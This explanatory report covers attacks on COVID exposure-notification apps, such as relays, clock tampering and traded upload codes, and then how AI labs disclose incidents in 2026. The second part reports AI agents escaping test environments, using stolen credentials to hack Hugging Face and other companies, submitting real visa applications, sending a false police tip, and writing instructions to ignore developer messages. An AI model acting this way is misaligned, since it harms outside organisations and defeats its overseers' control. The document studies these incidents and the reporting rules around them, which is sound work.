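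Vaudenay also predicts that people who care a great deal about privacy would be more willing to both use the app and report under a centralised system. Someone who distrusts the server might avoid a centralised app altogether, but would probably install a decentralised one and then refuse to report, because reporting would expose them to the public. He infers this from users' incentives and does not test it on actual users.

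DP-3T's white paper of 25 May addresses most of these objections. It does not dispute that a technically skilled user can find out when an infected person was nearby, but argues that the attacker still has to attach a name to the encounter and would probably break data protection law by doing so. The team adds that the system will still work if the risk keeps some people away, as long as a large part of the population uses it.

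The white paper also proposes two technical remedies. The first is to spread each identifier over several broadcasts, so that a phone has to receive a minimum number of pieces to reconstruct it. This would hinder someone who drives past Alice or listens from far away, but not someone who sits beside her for a quarter of an hour. It would probably also require changes to phones' Bluetooth chips. The second is to do the matching in a protected part of the phone's hardware that even the owner can't read. Vaudenay had called for much the same thing in April, and the DP-3T team thought it worthwhile for a later version.

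The two sides therefore agreed on much of what an attacker could do, but disagreed about how likely it was and whether a powerful server was the greater danger. The DP-3T team argued its side in separate analyses of two centralised designs, ROBERT and NTK, and in a guide to the risks of proximity tracing in general.

Vaudenay and a colleague, Martin Vuagnoux, later took their concerns about the Swiss app, SwissCovid, to the country's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC's *Security Issue Submission* sets out their findings alongside the centre's assessment. Dehaye and Reardon quote the centre as admitting that the design had "no real safeguard" against relaying or de-anonymisation, but adding that the few operators of suitable systems were under Swiss jurisdiction. Dehaye and Reardon's findings about X-Mode undercut that reassurance, because an analytics company abroad could collect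 the signals through apps on Swiss phones.

### The upload gives Alice away

Encryption hides the contents of a message but not the fact that a phone sent one. If only patients upload keys, then Alice's internet provider, or whoever runs the Wi-Fi in her café, can tell from the upload alone that she has tested positive.

DP-3T addressed this by having every phone send *dummy uploads*, fake reports that look the same as real ones to anyone watching the network. SwissCovid sent them at random intervals averaging five days. If a million phones did this, they would send about 200,000 dummy uploads a day. If 1,000 people also reported a real positive test that day, an upload that the café owner noticed would have only about a 1 in 200 chance of being real.

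The café owner might also check whether new keys appeared on the public list just after Alice's upload. To prevent this, Troncoso and colleagues recommend that the server publish reports in batches at set times. Batches offer less protection when there are few cases. If Alice is the only person to report before the next batch, anyone can see that all the daily keys in it belong to one phone and can follow that phone from one day to the next.

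The server receives Alice's keys and her internet address together, so dummy uploads don't hide her from it. The white paper recommends that the server not log addresses, so here her anonymity depends on the operator following that recommendation. *Target Privacy Threat Modeling for COVID-19 Exposure Notification Systems* (2020) lists identification through such communication data among the main threats. It also notes that Android phones shared data about the operation of exposure notification with Google if the "Usage and diagnostics" setting was on, as it was by default.

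### The apps and the companies behind them

A sound protocol gives limited protection if the app built on it is poorly secured. Mitra (2022), in *A Security & Privacy Analysis of US-based Contact Tracing Apps*, examined the code of 24 official Android apps built on the Google-Apple system and concluded that all of them violated their own privacy policies. Fourteen used unencrypted web connections, nine kept data in storage that other apps might be able to read, and six used weak encryption.

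Mitra reported that 20 apps collected the user's location despite promising not to, but the code he identified probably never received it. That code is in a library that apps with a dark colour theme import automatically, and it uses location to work out the local time. Mitra inspected the code without observing the apps in use, and his own list of the permissions they requested does not include location. Android normally withholds a phone's location from apps that lack this permission. Without the location finding, the apps from Arizona and Virginia would have no violations. Thirteen of the 24 apps contacted servers outside the United States, but only two of those had explicitly promised not to.

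Mitra also warns that 22 apps used a weak random number generator, which could make their identifiers predictable. This seems mistaken for the Bluetooth identifiers, because the operating system generates those, not the app. The audit is better evidence of careless development than of actual leaks, and it does not report that anyone used these flaws to identify a patient.

Having the operating system handle the identifiers protected them from badly written apps and inquisitive users. Troncoso and colleagues had listed this among their own remedies. But it also meant that users had to trust Google and Apple, which is the main objection in Hoepman (2021), *A Critique of the Google Apple Exposure Notification (GAEN) Framework*. Because the two companies control the software that generates the keys and stores the identifiers, users have to trust that the keys are random and that neither company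 will secretly retrieve them.

Hoepman also argues that the framework is decentralised only as long as Google and Apple enforce it. The operating system asks for the user's consent before it gives an app the keys to upload, but not before it checks for matches. An app could therefore send the result of each check to a government server, along with the user's identity, and the authorities would learn who had been exposed. Hoepman calls the protection against this "procedural", since it depends on Google and Apple noticing the problem when they review the app.

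He also worries that the police could report a murder victim's phone as infected to find out who had been near the victim, and that a government could use the same method to look for a journalist's sources. Both would need an app that passed on its matches, and Google and Apple would have to allow such an app. Hoepman gives no example of either company doing so or misusing the keys itself. He objects that the public has very few ways to check whether they do, and that two companies could dictate to elected governments how contact tracing would work.

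## How could false alerts be caused, and what kept them out?

Someone who wanted a rival team's goalkeeper to miss a match might have managed it with a false exposure alert, because health authorities expected people who received alerts to stay at home. Iovino, Vaudenay and Vuagnoux report in *On the Effectiveness of Time Travel to Inject COVID-19 Alerts* that an alert in Switzerland entitled its recipient to a free test, but a negative result did not end the quarantine.

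Mallory could create a *false report* by sitting near the goalkeeper for a quarter of an hour and later uploading her own keys, claiming to have tested positive although she was never ill. She could create a *false encounter* by picking up identifiers from someone who really is ill and rebroadcasting them outside the goalkeeper's house, where that person has never been. Health authorities could block most false reports but had much less control over false encounters.

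### A code from the health authority

The defence against false reports was *upload authorisation*, which checked that a person was allowed to report a positive test, usually with a one-time code. Google's *Public Health Authority Diagnosis Verification Protocol* describes one version.

When Alice tests positive, the health authority sends her a code, which her phone exchanges for a temporary token. The phone then computes a *keyed hash*, a short value that depends on a secret number and the daily keys it is about to upload. It sends the token and the hash to the authority's verification server, which signs a certificate containing the hash. The phone then sends the certificate, the daily keys and the secret number to a separate key server. That server recomputes the hash and publishes the keys only if the result matches the hash in the certificate and the signature is valid.

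Having two servers limits the information available to each. The verification server may have Alice's phone number, but it receives only the hash and can't identify which of the published keys are hers. The key server receives her keys but doesn't need her name. However, anyone with full records from both servers could link them. *A taxonomy of attacks on the exposure notification system* (Faria, Rutecka and Pinto, 2026) includes this kind of linking among 47 known attacks.

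Stronger cryptography could have prevented the linking, but as Troncoso and colleagues explain in their retrospective, it needs a more digitalised health system than most countries have. Most apps instead used simple codes and trusted the servers not to keep logs that could reveal the link. For example, APHL promised in *COVID-19 Exposure Notifications Expand Among Public Health Community* that the verification server shared by US states would store no personally identifiable information.

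Alice's report was anonymous to Bob but at best confidential to the health authority, which knew that she had tested positive and often had her phone number. Bob could believe an alert from a stranger because the authority knew who she was and had vouched for her test. The authority didn't have to take Alice's word for it, because a laboratory had examined her sample.

The codes differed in how long they lasted and in what they were tied to.

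| System | Who issued the code | How long it lasted | What it was tied to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's reference server | Health authority | Usually under an hour if read out, about 24 hours by text message | The keys the phone submitted after the test |
| SwissCovid | Health authority | 24 hours, single use | No check that the keys were genuine |
| Corona-Warn-App (Germany) | Test site, by QR code, or a telephone hotline | Single use | A registered test or hotline call, but not a phone's keys |
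| ROBERT (France) | Testing platform or health professional | 8 days or 60 minutes | Neither a phone nor the patient's contagious dates |
| DP-3T's strongest proposal | Health authority | Had to be recent | The keys on the phone before the test |

In DP-3T's strongest proposal, Alice's phone gives the health authority a *commitment*, a value that fixes her keys without revealing them, before she takes the test. If the test is positive, the authority signs the commitment, so she can't swap in someone else's keys afterwards. Morio, Esiyok and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Security Analysis of Exposure Notification Systems*, knew of no country that had used it. They suspected it required too close a connection between the app and the health authority's computers.

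### Waiting for the code

Even the simple codes led to complaints about delays. In late 2021, The Colorado Sun reported that people in Colorado who had tested positive were complaining of waiting days or even weeks for a code. A delay that long makes the app much less useful, because many contacts will already have passed the virus on by then.

Troncoso and colleagues rank code delivery among the least reliable parts of the system, because in most countries it depended on a manual step. Estonia used no codes and instead connected its app to national health records, but some patients had no way to log in to confirm their infection and so could not warn anyone. In Germany, people had to agree at the test site to have their result transferred. About two thirds did not, according to estimates in *Corona-Warn-App*, an article in the German pharmacy magazine PTA IN LOVE. They could still warn others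 by calling a hotline for a code, but many didn't know that.

From August 2021, Colorado let people report their own results by generating a code after a home test or a test elsewhere, and 3,603 people did so in about three months. Reports through the system rose 31%, although a delta wave in the same months probably accounts for some of the increase. Germany waited longer to accept home tests. PTA IN LOVE's *Warnung auch bei positivem Selbsttest* gives 18 January 2023 as the planned date for a version of the Corona-Warn-App that accepted them, and the app stopped sending warnings at the end of that April.

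Self-reporting let users get a code without a laboratory confirming their result. On the University of Alaska's *Self Report* page, users entered a mobile number and the date of their test, acknowledged that it was positive, and received a code by text message. The authority therefore verified little more than that the phone number worked. Needing a working number presumably made it tedious for one person to send hundreds of false reports, but it would not have stopped a malicious user from sending one. Colorado's officials welcomed the extra reports but gave no figure for how many were false, and it is hard to see how they could have found out.

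### Lending and selling a positive test

A genuine code doesn't prove that the infected person was near the people who receive alerts. *Contact Tracing* (2020), a survey of the technology's security risks, describes an attacker who takes a borrowed phone into bars at night to get close to soldiers. If the phone's owner then reports a positive test, the soldiers get alerts. Iovino and colleagues mention a variant in which a running dog carries the device. No check on the upload can catch these tricks, because the test, the code and the keys are all real, even though the patient wasn't with the phone.

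An infected person could also sell the right to report. The buyer broadcasts identifiers near the people they want to alarm, and the seller uploads the buyer's keys with a genuine code. Vaudenay had suggested that a market for this might develop. In *Terrorist Attacks for Fake Exposure Notifications in Contact Tracing Systems*, Avitabile, Friolo and Visconti (2021) designed such a market and argued that it would work against both SwissCovid and Immuni, the Italian app, because neither forced users to upload genuine keys. A blockchain program in their design holds both sides' deposits, so two strangers can trade without meeting or trusting each other.

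The key server signs its published list so that phones can verify it, but the signature also makes this trade easier because it proves to the buyer that the seller delivered. Hiding the signature would not stop the trade, since Avitabile and colleagues also describe a way for the seller to prove delivery without it.

They showed that the trade was feasible but did not show that anyone was doing it. Baumgärtner and colleagues had slightly stronger evidence. They had contact with someone in a dark-web community who supplied upload codes for the German app, and inferred that a market existed. They do not report buying or testing a code, so the supplier may have been a fraud.

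DP-3T's commitment would have made buying reports much more expensive, because the buyer would have had to recruit people before they knew their results. In one week of October 2020, 3.62% of German tests were positive, so a buyer would have had to sign up about 28 people on their way to a test for every successful upload. A later design by Griffy and Lysyanskaya (2023) combines the privacy of CleverParrot with guarantees against users who try to cause false alarms, but it came too late for the pandemic apps.

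Ordinary software mistakes could also allow false alerts. The Swiss server at first let the sender of a report turn off the check on their own credentials, but the developers fixed this. In Germany, anyone who learned the number inside a positive patient's QR code could request unlimited upload codes. Someone reported this to the developers in June 2020, and Morio and colleagues later proved that limiting each registration to one upload code prevents it.

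### A contact 40 kilometres away

When a Canadian parliamentary committee asked about false positives, Colin McKay of Google answered that the public health authority would control them, according to the record on openparliament.ca. That is a fair answer for false reports but not for false encounters, because the authority knows only that a patient is ill, not where someone else may have rebroadcast the patient's identifiers.

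Baumgärtner and colleagues placed small computers in Darmstadt, Marburg and Gießen and linked them over the internet, so that each rebroadcast the Bluetooth messages the others picked up. With this setup, which they call a wormhole, they got an early DP-3T app to record a contact between two phones 40 kilometres apart.

Their test of the Corona-Warn-App was more contrived. The researchers again lacked access to the Google-Apple interface, so they took a key that the official server had already published, recomputed its identifiers and sent those through the wormhole. They also had to set the receiving phone's clock back so that the phone would accept such old identifiers. The app reported one exposure, at low risk. This is good evidence that the app could not distinguish a relayed identifier from a local one, but weaker evidence that an attacker could have sent serious warnings to many people.

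The paper also seems to underestimate the effort an attack would take. It calculates that 65 devices in busy places would have been enough to hold at least one infected person's valid identifier at any moment in the summer of 2020, and only eight that October. But this assumes that every infected person reports. By the paper's figures only about one in ten did, so an attacker would need roughly ten times as many devices. The German app also gave encounters of under ten minutes a risk score of zero, so picking up a passer-by's signal for a few seconds was not enough to cause an alert.

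Exposure notification did not use location data, so a phone in Marburg could not detect that a message it received came from Gießen. A phone could reject such relayed messages if it also checked where they came from, or if the two phones had to reply to each other. Baumgärtner and colleagues warn that either change would probably create new privacy risks and use more battery. Faria and colleagues nevertheless recommend checking whether a contact is geographically plausible.

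Iovino and colleagues found a way to cause false encounters without a patient nearby. They remotely changed a phone's clock so that the phone accepted identifiers from keys that were already public. The Swiss cyber security centre judged the risk acceptable, partly because the attacker would typically have to be on site, and Google offered a $500 bug bounty. Some countries published keys that phones would still accept, so the attacker didn't need to change the clock. The service that connected Europe's apps later addressed this problem by making the national servers agree on when each key expired.

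### Twenty-seven attack patterns

Most of this research started with an attack somebody had thought of, but Morio and colleagues wanted to know whether there were attacks everyone had missed. They modeled three systems in Tamarin, a program that searches for proofs about security protocols: France's version of ROBERT, DP-3T as its designers originally specified it, and the Corona-Warn-App as the example of Google and Apple's scheme.

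The main property they tested was roughly that if Bob's phone shows he was exposed at a certain time, then another phone was near his at that time, and a health authority had declared that phone's owner contagious for a period that includes it. They assumed an attacker who could control how people moved and break into any phone, server or health authority.

The property immediately fails against such an attacker, and Tamarin returns an example attack. The researchers turned that example into a general pattern, such as "the attacker relays messages between an infected person's phone and Bob's". They then used Tamarin to try to prove that the property holds *unless* the attacker follows this pattern. Each time Tamarin found another attack, they added another exception, until it could prove the result. The final proof for ROBERT took more than 170,000 steps.

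Researchers identified 27 attack patterns, 11 for ROBERT, ten for DP-3T and six for the Corona-Warn-App. These totals are a poor guide to which system was safest, since DP-3T has more patterns than the Corona-Warn-App even though DP-3T's authorisation was stronger. The number of people an attacker can alarm with each pattern matters more.

Suppose ten friends want to cause false alerts, and one of them tests positive. With DP-3T's commitment, they can alert only the people who met that friend. Under the Corona-Warn-App, they can upload the keys of whichever friend met the most people, and so alert that friend's contacts instead. Under ROBERT, they can alert everyone who met any of the ten.

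The difference comes from what a patient uploads. ROBERT collects the identifiers that a patient's phone has received, so the friends can pool the identifiers from all their phones and send them as one patient's contacts. Morio and colleagues ran their own copy of the French server and found that it accepted more than a million identifiers from a single patient. In the decentralised systems, a patient can typically upload no more than 14 keys, and a false alert can reach Bob only if his phone has received a matching broadcast.

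ROBERT also made large relay attacks easier. An attacker could passively record many victims' identifiers and replay them near one patient. With DP-3T or the Corona-Warn-App, the attacker had to transmit near every victim for about ten minutes, which is harder and more conspicuous. Someone who took over ROBERT's central server could also alert any user. But ROBERT was better at blocking delayed replays, because it rejected messages more than a few seconds old, while the Corona-Warn-App tolerated two hours and DP-3T's low-cost design accepted an identifier at any time on the same day.

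Morio and colleagues conclude that ROBERT was more vulnerable to mass false notification. *Contact Tracing* argues that decentralised systems are more exposed, because a central authority can see a sudden surge of notifications and step in. An operator would surely notice a million contacts from one patient. But Morio and colleagues point out that a worker in a busy supermarket might really have hundreds or thousands, so any sensible limit would still allow a fairly large attack. Their argument seems stronger, at least for ROBERT as published. They had to infer parts of the French system from its public source code, and the government may have run it with different settings.

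One of the four researchers, Dennis Jackson, was also a member of the DP-3T team, but the models are public and anyone can rerun the proofs. The analysis assumes that the cryptography is unbreakable and that every phone's clock is right, so it could not have found the clock attack by Iovino and colleagues. It also doesn't cover privacy or alerts that should have gone out but didn't.

### Did anyone do it?

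There seems to be no publicly known case of mass false notifications in a live system. The closest evidence of abuse is the dark-web supplier, and that evidence is weak. Faria and colleagues place about a third of their 47 attacks in the false-alert category, but several of these are near duplicates, and the researchers do not estimate how likely any of them was or how much harm it did. In April 2022, Czybik, Arp and Rieck wrote that the practical risk of relay attacks was still largely unknown.

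The absence of known attacks is stronger evidence against large attacks than small ones. If half the staff of a hospital had received alerts on the same morning, someone would probably have asked why. A single goalkeeper who received a false alert would have had no reason to doubt it, and the authorities had little data to investigate with. Colorado, for example, could not see how many phones a report had alerted or whose they were.

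Attackers may also have had little to gain. The Swiss cyber security centre made this argument about the clock attack, saying that a risk assessment should consider whether anyone would benefit enough to justify the effort. For most people, a false alert meant a few days at home. An AI lab could gain more from sending a false warning, because a competitor might spend time looking for a fault it didn't have.

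## How do AI labs share incidents now, and who learns which lab it was?

In late 2026, an AI lab that wants to report an incident can tell other members of an industry group, a regulator, the organisation its model harmed, or the public. Only the industry group exists mainly to inform competitors, and none of the four seems to let the lab stay anonymous. In the year's best-known incidents, the public learned which lab was involved, usually because the lab identified itself.

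### How the incidents of 2026 came out

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed environment during an internal test of their hacking ability. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), the models used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to take the test's answers from the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents (AI systems that work without step-by-step instructions) had found a shared message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI later published a technical report and let outsiders investigate.

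At the end of July, Anthropic announced that three of its models had attacked outside targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. One attack spread to a real cybersecurity company. OpenAI's announcement about ten days earlier may have prompted Anthropic's.

Labs took longer to disclose other incidents. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government a month after discovering the breach, by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it, and did so only when *The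 Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

In October, Anthropic disclosed several more cases. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) discusses two of them. In one, a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. In the other case, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months.

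Most of that delay passed before Anthropic knew anything had happened. In the Medicare case, Fischer and Presta count the month from when OpenAI found the breach. A deadline that runs from discovery would have made a large difference to the Australian government but very little to the Philadelphia police.

All of these incidents affected someone outside the lab, who might have noticed and complained. On 16 September, OpenAI announced six incidents, the earliest from the previous October, about 11 months before (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*). In one, models had used an internal software repository to swap requests and answers between training runs that were supposed to be separate. In another, an unreleased model had written instructions into its own summaries telling it to ignore messages from the developer, and OpenAI found 27 such summaries. No outsider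 could have seen these two incidents, and a rival training a similar model would probably have wanted to know about both much sooner.

OpenAI announced a new procedure on the same day. Any employee can flag a suspected case for safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which usually involve third parties, can take longer. Employees can appeal to senior leaders if they think the company was wrong not to disclose a case. These deadlines are short by the standards of 2026, but OpenAI decides which cases qualify, and legal or security obligations can delay the details.

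The list of known incidents includes only those that affected an outsider or that a lab chose to publish, so it is a poor guide to how many there were.

### What American law required

American law mostly did not require the labs to report any of this. Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires a company to report that its agents have broken out. They also doubt that the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies, because it requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. That person is hard to identify when an AI system acts by itself.

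State law is more specific. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They have 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life, and according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, that report goes to law enforcement. The same analysis describes the catastrophic risks the bill was meant to address as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to the San Francisco Public Press, lawmakers weakened the bill's provision on hacking so that companies have to report it only when someone is physically harmed.

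At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. If an attack by 700 agents on another company's servers is too minor, an ordinary near miss seems unlikely to qualify.

When a lab reports an incident under SB 53, the state learns its name but competitors are unlikely to. The text of the law, as published by Counsel Stack, exempts the reports from California's public records act. Officials who pass a report on must first consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. From 2027, the office will also publish a yearly summary, which by law must be anonymised and aggregated. CalMatters (2025) suggested the summary might clarify how far AI models can attack infrastructure or act without human direction, but noted that it would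 not name the models.

SB 53 reports are confidential in the sense used earlier, and only the yearly summary is meant for everyone. The summary will give other labs little warning, because an incident in January might not appear in it until the following year, and it may leave out the details another lab would need to check its own models. Even with names removed, if only one incident qualifies in a year, rivals can probably guess which of the few possible companies had it.

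The law also lets members of the public report incidents, according to the bill text published by the law firm Sidley. The state can therefore learn of an incident that a company doesn't report, but only if someone outside the company can see it.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027 and cut the deadline to 72 hours. Fischer and Presta write that both use essentially the same definition as California, and that no breakout so far has clearly met it. Before the New York bill became law, the San Francisco Public Press wrote that it required reports even when serious harm was only possible. Fischer and Presta's account is more recent, so the broader wording was probably dropped. A shorter deadline helps little if the definition excludes the incidents that rivals most want to hear about.

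### Has the European Commission opened an investigation?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The accompanying code of practice sets specific deadlines for companies that sign it. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, signatories must file a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must cover the chain of events, the harm, the model's role in it and the root cause.

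This would give a rival a lot of useful information, but it goes to the authorities. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, points out that the EU does not require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but it's unclear whether it had to. Fischer and Presta explain that the Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights and serious harm to property, and that the attack arguably caused none of these. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches but aren't binding.

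Accounts differ on what the Commission did next. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office reportedly judged insufficient before sending formal requests for information. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta wrote that the office had "opened an investigation" into the Hugging Face attack.

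As of 6 December, the Commission was preparing for formal investigations but had not opened any. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg in early December that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or slip to January. The earlier reports were probably using "investigation" in its everyday sense.

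If it does open them, the companies could face fines of up to 3% of their yearly sales. They might have a defence, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers such incidents. The sources who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

### The White House process

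In October 2026, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Because there is no federal law, it is unclear what would happen to a company that didn't. The task force formally met for the first time a few days later. It gave Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, the job of designing a way for labs to tell the federal government about hacks, breaches and similar events.

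One day after that meeting, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary practices for incidents that occur while developers train and test advanced agents. Hoefer explains that the practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and thereby compromises the limits or safeguards its operator had set. An attack by someone else, such as hiding instructions in a web page the agent is reading, doesn't count.

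This definition is much broader than California's because it applies even if nobody outside the lab is affected. The visa applications seem to fit it, and so might some of the six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September. The practices also cover near misses, defined as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, and set up channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the three agencies. Under the practices, labs should preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with and work out the root cause before they restart the system.

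A lab that follows these practices gives its name to the federal government. Hoefer warns that a candid report can establish what the company knew and when, which is useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as well as to someone preventing the next incident.

### Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum's channel is the only one of these designed for leading labs to inform one another. The Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025, and the pilot covers the six companies listed earlier.

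The Frontier Model Forum limits sharing to vulnerabilities, threats, and "capabilities of concern". Vulnerabilities include *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Threats come from people trying to break into or manipulate a model. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously.

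The agreement also allows recipients to use the information for only nine purposes, including security, safety research, testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. A company that learns how a rival's model escaped a test environment can use this to strengthen its own environment, but not to build a more capable product. The Forum says it built legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Competition authorities might otherwise object to competitors exchanging information.

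The Hugging Face attack would fit the last category, since it involved both hacking and autonomy. But as the Forum describes the agreement, no event requires a member to file a report and there is no deadline for filing one, so a member can apparently keep an incident to itself.

The Forum doesn't say whether members learn which company supplied a piece of information. It says it brings together the teams who work on each problem, which suggests that the teams know which companies they are dealing with. The Future of Life Institute reviewed the labs in late 2025 and called the details of implementation and use unclear.

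The clearest public example of the agreement's members working together is from April 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about attempts by Chinese competitors to extract results from their models. This shows rivals can cooperate, but they had a common opponent and none of them had to admit a failure, so it is weaker evidence that OpenAI would have told Anthropic about its message boards.

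In its May 2026 brief, the Forum reports that the first year of sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms. The brief gives no figures and no example of a member describing its own incident. It is not known whether any of that summer's incidents were shared through the Forum before they became public.

The Forum also leaves out several companies that might have relevant incidents. The Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI systematically shares incident data with other companies. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai must report unlawful content to their own authorities, but those rules weren't written for AI agents that escape from test environments. The Forum says it wants to include more frontier companies.

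### The SAFE draft

On 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the Linux Foundation published a draft for a new incident-reporting channel called the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The draft came from the Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA had launched in July and which already had more than 120 members. Hugging Face, one of the victims of that summer's incidents, helped write it, along with NVIDIA, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Red Hat.

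SAFE is more demanding than the Forum's agreement. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would have to report when an AI system gets into someone else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects this is unauthorised. They would also have to report certain near misses and keep records of the prompts, the agent's actions and the credentials it used.

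Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and a belief that the environment was simulated doesn't remove the duty to report. Anthropic's July incidents, in which a supposedly closed test was connected to the internet, would therefore have been reportable.

Under the draft, a member would tell affected organisations as soon as possible and, according to Cybersecurity Dive, would tell customers about a credible exposure of their data within 72 hours. A confidential report to SAFE would be due within four business days, a preliminary public report within 30 days and an update on repairs within 90. If the companies had been members and met these deadlines, the Australian government would have heard from OpenAI within days instead of a month, and the public would have heard about Gemini about a month earlier. The draft allows members to delay publication for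 security, legal or investigative reasons.

The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation as a model. NASA removes a pilot's name before sharing the lessons, whereas SAFE would keep a lab's identity confidential only long enough to start an investigation. The lab would normally publish its own report within a month, presumably under its own name. Axios notes that SAFE has no formal safe harbour, a legal promise not to use a report to punish whoever made it.

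The draft's other problem was that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose models caused the incidents described above, were not members of the alliance as of 4 August. Amazon joined that day, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. The alliance argues that open models are essential to AI security, which may not appeal to companies that keep their best models closed. Joining the alliance also does not amount to a promise to follow SAFE.

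The alliance moved to the Linux Foundation at the start of September. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, thought this would make companies more willing to contribute, because they would no longer worry that NVIDIA controlled the alliance. SAFE was still a draft that month, and the alliance's website listed it as a current request for comments (Open Secure AI Alliance, *AI security has to be built in the open*).

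The table compares SAFE with the other channels.

| Channel | Who reports to whom | What triggers a report | How fast | Who learns the lab's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum agreement | Six companies, to one another | Nothing; members choose | No published deadline | Probably the other members |
| SAFE (draft) | Members, to the exchange | Unauthorised access, breach of confidential data, continued probing, some near misses | 4 business days | The exchange and those affected; usually the public within 30 days |
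| OpenAI's procedure | OpenAI, to the public | Cases its staff judge fit to disclose | 6 or 12 business days, or longer if complex | Everyone |
| California's SB 53 | Developers, to the state | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | State officials |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 (from 2027) | Developers, presumably to the state | Essentially as in California | 72 hours | Presumably state officials |
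| EU AI Act and code | Developers of the most powerful models, to the AI Office | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code | The AI Office |
| US federal practices | Developers, to NIST, the NSA and CISA | Control incidents and near misses | Voluntary | Federal agencies |

### Should labs have to report near misses?

GovAI argued in a brief published on 18 September that existing rules do not reliably get incidents reported, independently investigated or used to make other labs safer. GovAI also pointed out that the public learned about the recent incidents only from independent researchers, the labs themselves, companies that agents had hacked, and government testers. OpenAI's voluntary investigation of the Hugging Face attack produced concrete lessons, but its limited scope left important questions unanswered.

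GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases. Developers would have to preserve specified data, plan how to fix the failure and show that they had fixed it, and the lessons would go to the whole industry. GovAI also wants governments to pilot safe harbours that encourage early, candid reports.

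The Forum would keep the sharing of near misses voluntary, so that a duty to report doesn't discourage labs from talking to each other. It warns that a broad definition of a reportable incident would give regulators too many trivial reports, and that a vague one would lead each company to report different things. It also says tight deadlines can force companies to report before they understand what happened.

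The 2026 incidents give little support to the Forum's concern about deadlines. OpenAI waited until it understood more about the Medicare breach, then apologised for waiting. SAFE and the EU's code both address the problem with a short first report and a fuller one later.

The concern about volume is more convincing. Near misses far outnumber harm events in other fields, and a lab running thousands of agents could have many, depending on the definition. SAFE would require reports of only "certain" near misses, and the federal practices cover only those with a foreseeable or imminent risk. Regulators could copy either approach, although someone would still have to decide which near misses must be reported.

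It is harder to tell whether mandatory reporting would make labs share less with each other. OpenAI reported an attack to the AI Office that it may not have been obliged to report, and it may now face a formal investigation. Other labs may conclude that reporting puts them at risk of investigation. But the attack was already public, and Anthropic faces the same possibility, so the Commission might have acted even without OpenAI's report. Labs also had the Forum's voluntary channel throughout 2026, but there is no public evidence that it gave any of them an early warning about a rival's escaped agents.

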